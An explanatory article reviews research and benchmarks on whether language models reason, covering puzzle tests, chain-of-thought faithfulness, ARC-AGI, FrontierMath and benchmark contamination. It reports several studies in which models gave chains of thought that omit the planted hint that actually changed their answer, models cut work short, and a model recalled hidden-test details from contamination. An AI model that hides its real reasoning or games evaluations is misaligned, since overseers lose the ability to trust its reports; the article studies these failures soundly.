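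The team defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. Later evidence counts against the general hypothesis under that definition. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) cite reported solutions of open problems, such as the one OpenAI claimed for the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to handle problems unlike those in their training. Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and it had no existing solution for a model to recall.

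### Puzzles that grow longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested models on puzzles whose difficulty the team could adjust. They had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 edition. This suggested that the older questions had leaked into the models' training data. Puzzles partly avoid this problem because researchers can make them longer without changing the rules. A simulator can also check every move.

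The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. Five disks take at least 31 moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

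The team tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Ordinary versions of the same models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write shorter chains of thought, though they were well below their length limit.

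Two findings seemed especially damaging. When the team put the full solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web. They concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

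Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. It argued that the models had reached their output length limits. That doesn't fit the sizes where the collapse began, because a list of 255 moves takes about 2,550 tokens (small pieces of text), at about 10 per move, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and argues that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

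Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models made wrong moves long before the end, typically around move 40 of the 255. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. A later study, *Lost in Context* (2026), gives Lawsen more support. It separates Tower of Hanoi failures due to lack of capability from those due to "context anxiety", roughly a model's tendency to cut its work short when it still has room. It attributes 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of R1's to context anxiety, but only 11% of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's. So stopping early may explain many of the failures in Apple's tests, but it seems to matter much less for some later models.

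Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

Lawsen's point about River Crossing was much stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving it. The team has since dropped those cases, but noted that the collapse had already occurred at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boats, the kind on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences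 of moves work. The barrier Apple found in River Crossing was therefore specific to the models it tested, since another model from the same year did not share it.

### Why long puzzles defeat models

Newer models still collapse, but at higher levels of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable through every level of River Crossing. GPT-5 Pro also passed every level up to the sixth on a logic puzzle that most of the other models failed from the third level on. However, no model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about pouring water between jugs.

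Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with a genuine algorithm should lose accuracy gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse suddenly. This inference is weak because small errors compound over a long chain of moves, as a formula in their own paper implies. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the nine-disk puzzle less than 1% of the time. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly but slipped once in a hundred moves would produce the same curve.

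A steady error rate doesn't fully explain the failures either. With a steady rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move whatever the number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a formula with independent errors fits the data badly. They propose that at each step a model is slightly imprecise in picking out the few earlier tokens that matter and ignoring the rest, and that this imprecision accumulates over a long task until the model produces a wrong token.

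Their formula predicts accuracy from the length of the task, c, and two numbers that they fit to each model and prompt: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, q. When q is 2, it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight kinds of task, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one.

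If the collapse comes from accumulated noise, developers can push it back by reducing the noise, and forecasters can infer little about the next model's limit from the present one. The formula also implies that the number of disks is a bad measure of progress. Accuracy depends on r × c², so a model needs a noise rate four times lower to handle a task twice as long, and one more disk makes the task about twice as long. A model with one-sixteenth of the noise would gain only two disks, so a forecaster who tracked disks instead of errors would miss most of the improvement.

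The noise will probably never reach zero, so some puzzles will always be too long for a model to solve unaided. People have the same limit, and they deal with it by using paper or computers.

### Tests with and without tools

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing the moves. The models nearly always succeeded with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, though Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that the program is famous and probably appears in the training data. They compare the exercise to letting a student use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

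That is a fair objection to the Tower of Hanoi as a test of programming. Koplow and colleagues avoid it by generating a new problem each time. Each problem is based on a hidden formula, made of many small terms, that turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The model receives the terms up to a certain point, along with 32 example rows, and must pick the next term from 220 possibilities. The known terms obscure the effect of the next one, so the model has to work out their effect on each row and cancel it. The depth is the number of known terms. About half of them affect any given row, so cancelling them across the 32 rows takes about 240 small checks at depth 15 and about 2,000 at depth 127.

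OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both from 2026, gave these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Depth 15 | Depth 127 | Depth 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6, no tools | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Sol 5.6, running code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Opus 4.8, no tools | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Opus 4.8, running code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six misses with code at depth 255 were server errors.

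Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing the program was enough without running it. They let two smaller models solve one step with code, left the successful program in view, and then asked for the next step without letting them run any code. Both performed at about chance level. So the models could write a program that solved the problem but could not carry out the calculation themselves.

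This counts as a failure of reasoning if reasoning requires the model itself to execute every step exactly, but someone who judges by results will look at the rows with code. Those rows are the relevant ones for most forecasts of AI power, since an AI researcher will have a computer. The results without tools are a reason for caution mainly about work in which a long series of steps can't be handed to a program, such as a complicated argument in ordinary language.

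### Instructions that go against habit

"Stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, has come to mean a system that only recombines patterns of words. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this idea, that everything a model writes can be explained by which symbols tend to appear near which others. They described invented languages in plain English, gave no examples, and chose rules that conflict with ordinary usage. A model that only continued familiar patterns should get these rules wrong.

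In one translation task, the first language marks the past with -qw, the present with -jx and the future with -kz. The second uses -jx for the past, -kz for the present and -qw for the future. A verb that ends in -qw must end in -jx after translation, and a model that copied the ending would put the verb in the future tense. The full task has about 15 such rules. A harder task has about 17, and its correct answers share no characters with the prompt.

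The team ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, testing Qwen with and without a chain of thought. It also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

In the simplest and best-controlled experiment, the researchers gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition, they told the model to ignore the list and write an ordinary story. In the other, they said the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models just repeat what is in their prompt, both stories should be full of rare pairs. With GPT-4o, rare pairs made up 0.2% of the typical ordinary story and 57% of the typical story in the new language. OLMo and Qwen with a chain of thought showed similar gaps. Stories from Llama, which had no training in following instructions,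 did not reliably differ between the two conditions.

In another experiment, the researchers told the models to add an irrelevant verb beside every main verb. When they specified that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs. In the hardest translation task, however, only Qwen with its chain of thought came close to the correct answer. Its typical answer scored 0.65 for similarity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o was next at 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

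Zimmerman and colleagues infer that models can form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction, but they explicitly do not claim that this is reasoning or resembles human understanding. A sceptic can reply that the strong version of the parrot idea is easy to refute. Kambhampati, who puts reasoning models somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, could accept all of these results. The steep drop on the unfamiliar symbols even fits his view, and Zimmerman and colleagues agree that familiar patterns still strongly influence what models write.

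After this study, forecasters can no longer argue that models will never do a scientist's work because they only repeat patterns of words. That description was already wrong for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But the study doesn't show how fast models' ability to reason is growing or how far it extends.

### Whether a chain of thought shows how the model got its answer

All of these tests rely mainly on the model's answers. Grading the steps in the chain of thought would be more direct, but it works only if the chain is faithful, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Lawrence and Maasch warn that nothing guarantees this, and cite several studies, including Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023). They also cite d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) for the finding that "aha" moments, when a model seems to notice a mistake and change course, may be rarer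 and matter less than people thought.

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a hint, such as adding to a multiple-choice question that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then switches its answer from B to C, and its chain of thought supports C without mentioning the professor, the chain has left out the real reason for the switch. Turpin and colleagues found models doing this, as did Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

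A chain of thought can be incomplete and still help a model reach its answer. The clearest evidence among the experiments above is Qwen's performance on the hardest translation task. Qwen was far ahead of every other model with its chain of thought and lost nearly all of that lead without it. Chains plausibly matter most when a model has to keep track of many intermediate results. On an easy question, the model may already have the answer, and the chain may be little more than a justification.

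The length of a chain of thought is also an uncertain measure of effort. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that the models they tested wrote less on harder puzzles, and inferred that the models were making less effort. A model that writes little may have given up, or it may have done part of the work without writing it down.

Forecasters who are waiting for proof that models reason by the right process therefore can't rely on chains of thought. They will have to look at how models perform on altered problems or at what happens inside the models.

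## Benchmark scores as a measure of reasoning

Few forecasters run controlled experiments of their own. Most rely on benchmark scores, which developers publish with each major model. A score records how many of a particular set of questions a model got right, and anyone who wants to conclude something about reasoning has to add assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as a formula:

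M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models, A for the assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and". Suppose a model scores 90% on logic puzzles, and someone concludes that it will spot the flaws in a legal argument. One assumption in A is that puzzles and legal arguments draw on the same ability. If they don't, the conclusion may be false even though the score is accurate.

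### Five kinds of validity

Nobody can check construct validity directly, so psychologists check several narrower properties. One is content validity, which is how fully a test covers the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. A reasoning test made up only of number sequences has low content validity because it leaves out deduction and planning. The choice of questions can also narrow a test in less obvious ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Contestants can't use calculators, so the organisers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score may not show how well it would handle larger numbers.

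A test has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with scores on tests of related abilities. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. If the models with the best reasoning scores had poor working memory, researchers would have reason to doubt the reasoning test.

Discriminant validity means that scores do not depend on abilities unrelated to the one being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON. On these benchmarks, a model that makes formatting errors, such as leaving out a bracket, can score below a model that reasons less well.

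A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores agree with some outcome outside the test. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, imagines someone using reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms. This makes sense only if models with higher scores fill in the forms better. A model's ranking can differ even between neighbouring fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on maths benchmarks but not on software engineering, so a company that chose its programming model by maths scores could have picked the wrong one.

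Predictive validity, a score's agreement with a later outcome, matters most for forecasting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, claims in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that between late 2024 and late 2025 the first two versions signalled the arrival of the reasoning abilities behind today's coding agents. However, the foundation made this claim after the event and based it on a single technological shift. A better check would be to record many models' scores now and see in a year whether the scores predicted which models were most useful in research.

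If a long record of such checks showed that crossword scores reliably predict how much research a model will do, a forecaster could use them without knowing whether crosswords require reasoning. But models and their uses change too quickly for long records to build up, so forecasters usually argue that the test measures reasoning and that research requires reasoning. The first claim needs support from the other kinds of validity.

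### How often designers define what they measure

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers support that first step. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced those to 522. A team of 29 experts then reviewed those 522 by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

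The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it. Two experts independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the percentages that follow are approximate.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies release without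 peer review, which include some of the best known.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. They want designers to:

1. define what they are measuring, including what doesn't count (repeating a memorised answer, for instance, is not reasoning)
2. keep other skills from affecting the score
3. choose tasks that represent the whole range
4. acknowledge the limitations of any material they reuse
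5. check whether models have already seen the questions
6. use statistics to compare models
7. study the errors that models make
8. explain why the test is valid

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, and judge it generally valid as a test of school maths. They are less comfortable about treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning in general, which is how many forecasters would want to use it. The benchmark's creators said that its difficulty came from reading comprehension as well as logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would measure the two separately.

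### Two ways to justify a claim about reasoning

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another. Their procedure has four steps: state the conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. They also split large conclusions into smaller ones. Inferring a general ability from a score, for example, requires generalising from the test questions to new questions of the same kind, then to other benchmarks, and then to the task as a whole. They add that researchers measuring something as abstract as reasoning need a theory of what it is and how it relates to other abilities.

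Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to ImageNet, a benchmark in which models label photographs. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence of which model is better, but much weaker evidence of how often a model will be right elsewhere. This is a problem for forecasters, who often extrapolate absolute scores to predict when they will cross a threshold.

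In the 2026 paper, Freiesleben argues that this approach gives little help with working out what reasoning is. Freiesleben's remedy draws on the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of relations it is expected to have with other constructs and with things people can observe. Researchers would specify this network before writing any test questions. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check across many models whether that score correlates with other abilities as the network predicts.

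Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory, and the top level is a single general factor. Such a network is easier to test with models than with people, because researchers can give a model hundreds of tests.

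Freiesleben rejects a third approach, the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. This view would suit anyone who holds a process definition of reasoning, but to apply it, researchers would have to find reasoning inside a model. So far they have mostly identified the mechanisms of much narrower behaviours.

The two papers are compatible, and Freiesleben and Zezulka allow a network to serve as the theory that their procedure requires. The 2025 paper starts from a particular conclusion, while the 2026 paper starts from the meaning of the construct. The 2025 procedure is enough for a forecaster who predicts an outcome directly from a score. A forecaster who argues that a model can reason and will therefore be able to do research also needs the network.

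One weakness of the network is that scores alone can't show why a result contradicts it. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory doesn't predict. The reasoning tests may be bad, or abilities may be related differently in models than in humans. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

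### ARC-AGI, a benchmark built from a definition

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to fit his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. A task in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The first grid in a pair might contain several blue shapes, and the second only the largest, now red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule and needs no knowledge beyond basics such as objects and simple geometry. Since everyone starts with the same few examples, differences in score are supposed to reflect how well a system learns from them.

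In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models without reasoning training did poorly at any size. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5%. The breakthrough then came with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

Version 2 of the ARC-AGI benchmark, released in March 2025, has the same format as version 1, but its tasks take more steps to solve. People take about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds for version 1. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each task without training. In December 2025, the best commercial model in ARC Prize's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, while the best competition entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task.

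Version 3, from March 2026, consists of small video games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets 25% for that level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more.

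At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. ARC Prize stopped each attempt at five times the human number of actions, so any completed level was worth roughly 4% or more. Opus 4.6 can therefore have finished at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight, so its score was low mainly because it failed to finish levels, not because it wasted moves on the ones it finished. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one common failure in two slightly later models with similar scores, in which a model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

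The situation changed within six months. The table gives percentages from ARC Prize's *Results* for some models released between July and November 2026.

| Model | Released | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
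| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Some of these differences come from how the models were set up. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at best 62.7%, for about $26,000, when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9%, for about $19,000, when OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories. A person playing the game remembers their earlier thinking, so the second setup seems the fairer comparison. Chollet takes a similar view in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepting general settings that any customer can use but ruling out software written for the benchmark.

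In a run at a different setting, which scored 98.6%, GPT-6 Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. The result did settle this point, because ARC Prize's expectation was clear and turned out to be wrong.

The score didn't settle whether the models are intelligent in Chollet's sense. It counts only actions within the game, not prior training, so a model may need few actions because it has already learned so much. The score also excludes cost. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game across 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

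ARC Prize describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. So the dispute is now about whether models can do useful work when nobody has defined success, rather than whether they can learn an unfamiliar game.

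### FrontierMath and problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run code as it works, and submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

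In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's expert-written problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Before the correction, some models had presumably lost points for right answers. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, and all but twelve are private.

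GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems (13%) in Epoch AI's 2025 evaluation. On 29 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the private part of the corrected Tier 4, in an Epoch AI evaluation listed in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, but access alone can't explain GPT-5 Pro's results on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions in 2025, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, and five of those were among the 20 held back. A score of 100% would also require solving problems that OpenAI never had.

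Even a perfect score would leave much of a mathematician's work untested. Someone else chose the question, already knows the answer, and put that answer in a form that a program can check. The model doesn't have to submit a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, therefore uses 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four models tested scored zero.

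By 29 October, however, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had released more than 700 proofs that month, which settled many of the problems at once. The 3% score measured what one model could do in a single attempt on a small budget, and was a poor guide to what AI could achieve with more effort.

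Adamczewski and Bloom still want a fixed test because, as the mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out, companies announce their successes and not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They also warn that their scores may understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and run out of budget while translating it into Lean. On the other hand, a solution to an open problem may need only a small change to a known method, and experts can take a long time to decide whether it contains an important new idea. A forecaster who thinks research depends on such ideas needs the experts' judgement as well as the score.

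### Contamination, training towards the test and saturation

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. OpenAI found a serious case in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems. It had launched the benchmark in August 2024 after hiring engineers to remove bad problems from an earlier version. Companies then reported scores on it for most major models, and OpenAI used it to track how well AI could work without supervision.

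By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons to distrust the scores. One was contamination, which OpenAI tested for by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the exact wording of some problems or the original programmer's solution. Google's model reproduced details of both the problem and the solution when given only the problem's identification number.

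OpenAI's other reason was that many problems were faulty. It audited 138 problems that its model o3 had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. For example, one test required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% Epoch AI had cited. A model with no inside knowledge should therefore struggle to score above about 84%, and the leading score was already close to that. Because the benchmark was nearly saturated, the slowdown was not evidence that AI had stalled.

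Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In its chain of thought for one of them, the model recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. Those problems are worth about six points, as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months. Because one fault lowered scores and the other raised them, simply adding or subtracting a few points could not correct for both.

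OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks, perhaps partly because some tests are so lax that incomplete work passes.

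Developers can also train towards a test without ever seeing its questions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, they could do this for the first two versions of its ARC-AGI benchmark by having a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, possibly over millions of puzzles. The hidden test puzzles would then resemble ones the model had trained on. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of plain numbers, referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This shows that the model's training included ARC-AGI material, but not how much of its score depended on that material.

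Purpose-built software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one version 3 game from 0% to 97.1%. Researchers had designed the software around a few of the public games, and on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. To reduce the problem, the foundation keeps most of the version 3 games private and makes them deliberately different from the public ones. The Erdős benchmark avoids leaked answers by using problems that nobody had solved, although once a solution is published, later models may learn it.

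### Whether sceptics move the goalposts

People who expect rapid progress often complain that sceptics name a task that would require real reasoning, then name another once a model does it. ARC-AGI is an obvious target for this complaint, since it is now on its third version and its designers are thinking about what comes next.

Sceptics reply that each success showed the test had measured less than people thought. The ARC-AGI scores give this some support. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, both score 96.5% on version 1 and are about two points apart on version 2, but on version 3 one scores 72% and the other under 3%. Differences in test settings may explain part of the gap, but the first two versions clearly did not measure something that matters when a model has to explore an unfamiliar game.

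A sceptic can always make this reply. Freiesleben's advice to suspect the benchmark first is sensible when a score conflicts with other evidence, but a sceptic who suspects every test as soon as a model passes it can never be proved wrong. The reply is fair when there is independent evidence of a fault in the benchmark, such as the memorised solutions in SWE-bench Verified or a model's failure at a closely related task. It is much weaker for version 3, where leading models beat the human baseline on private games designed to be unlike the public ones. The remaining objection is that the games are closed and tidy, which was already true in March.

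ARC Prize can defend its benchmark better than most, because it says it made clear at the launch of version 3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It considered passing necessary for AGI but not sufficient. If so, the scores below 1% in March 2026 were good evidence that models were not yet AGI, but little evidence of how long the remaining gap would take to close. They did not justify the inference that AGI was decades away.

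Sceptics can also be right about what a test measured and still make bad forecasts. AI systems took about five years to do well on version 1 of ARC-AGI, about 16 months to pass 90% on version 2, and less than six months to pass 90% on version 3. If each test captured only part of reasoning, models have been acquiring the parts faster and faster, and a sceptic who proposes a fourth test needs a reason to expect it to last longer. Three tests from one group are not enough to establish a trend, though, especially as developers now pay close attention to them. Open-ended research may also prove harder to turn into a test, which would also make it harder to train for.

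## Combined scores and the problem of scale

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so no single one can track progress for long. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single number fitted to all its scores. An index has no maximum, so a forecaster can extend its trend without the 100% limit of a benchmark score. The trend's usefulness depends on what the index measures and whether a ten-point gain always means the same amount of progress.

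### How an index turns many scores into one

A plain average would be misleading, because models take different tests. A model tested only on easy benchmarks could come out ahead of a better one tested only on hard ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the students and the difficulty of the exams together. Epoch AI applies it to language models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

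score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- **score(m,b)** is the score, from 0 to 1, that model m should get on benchmark b.
- **C_m** is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- **D_b** is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- **α_b** is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes that level.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

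On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is about one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(−1) is about 0.27. A model that scores 88% is about two units above it, because σ(2) is about 0.88. The two models are therefore about three units apart.

The same arithmetic can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose one model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The new benchmark is then three units harder. If a second model scores 50% on the old benchmark and a third scores 50% on the new one, the third model is three units more capable than the second.

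Epoch AI has to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope at once, from a table with many gaps. The slopes make a large difference. The coding benchmark WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same estimated difficulty, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI sets the size of a point arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the leading models without reasoning training. If the faster trend continues, the best score at the end of 2026 will be about 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

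*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that set out the method, found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time. The calculation did not use release dates or computing power, so the trend was not built into it.

### What the single number measures

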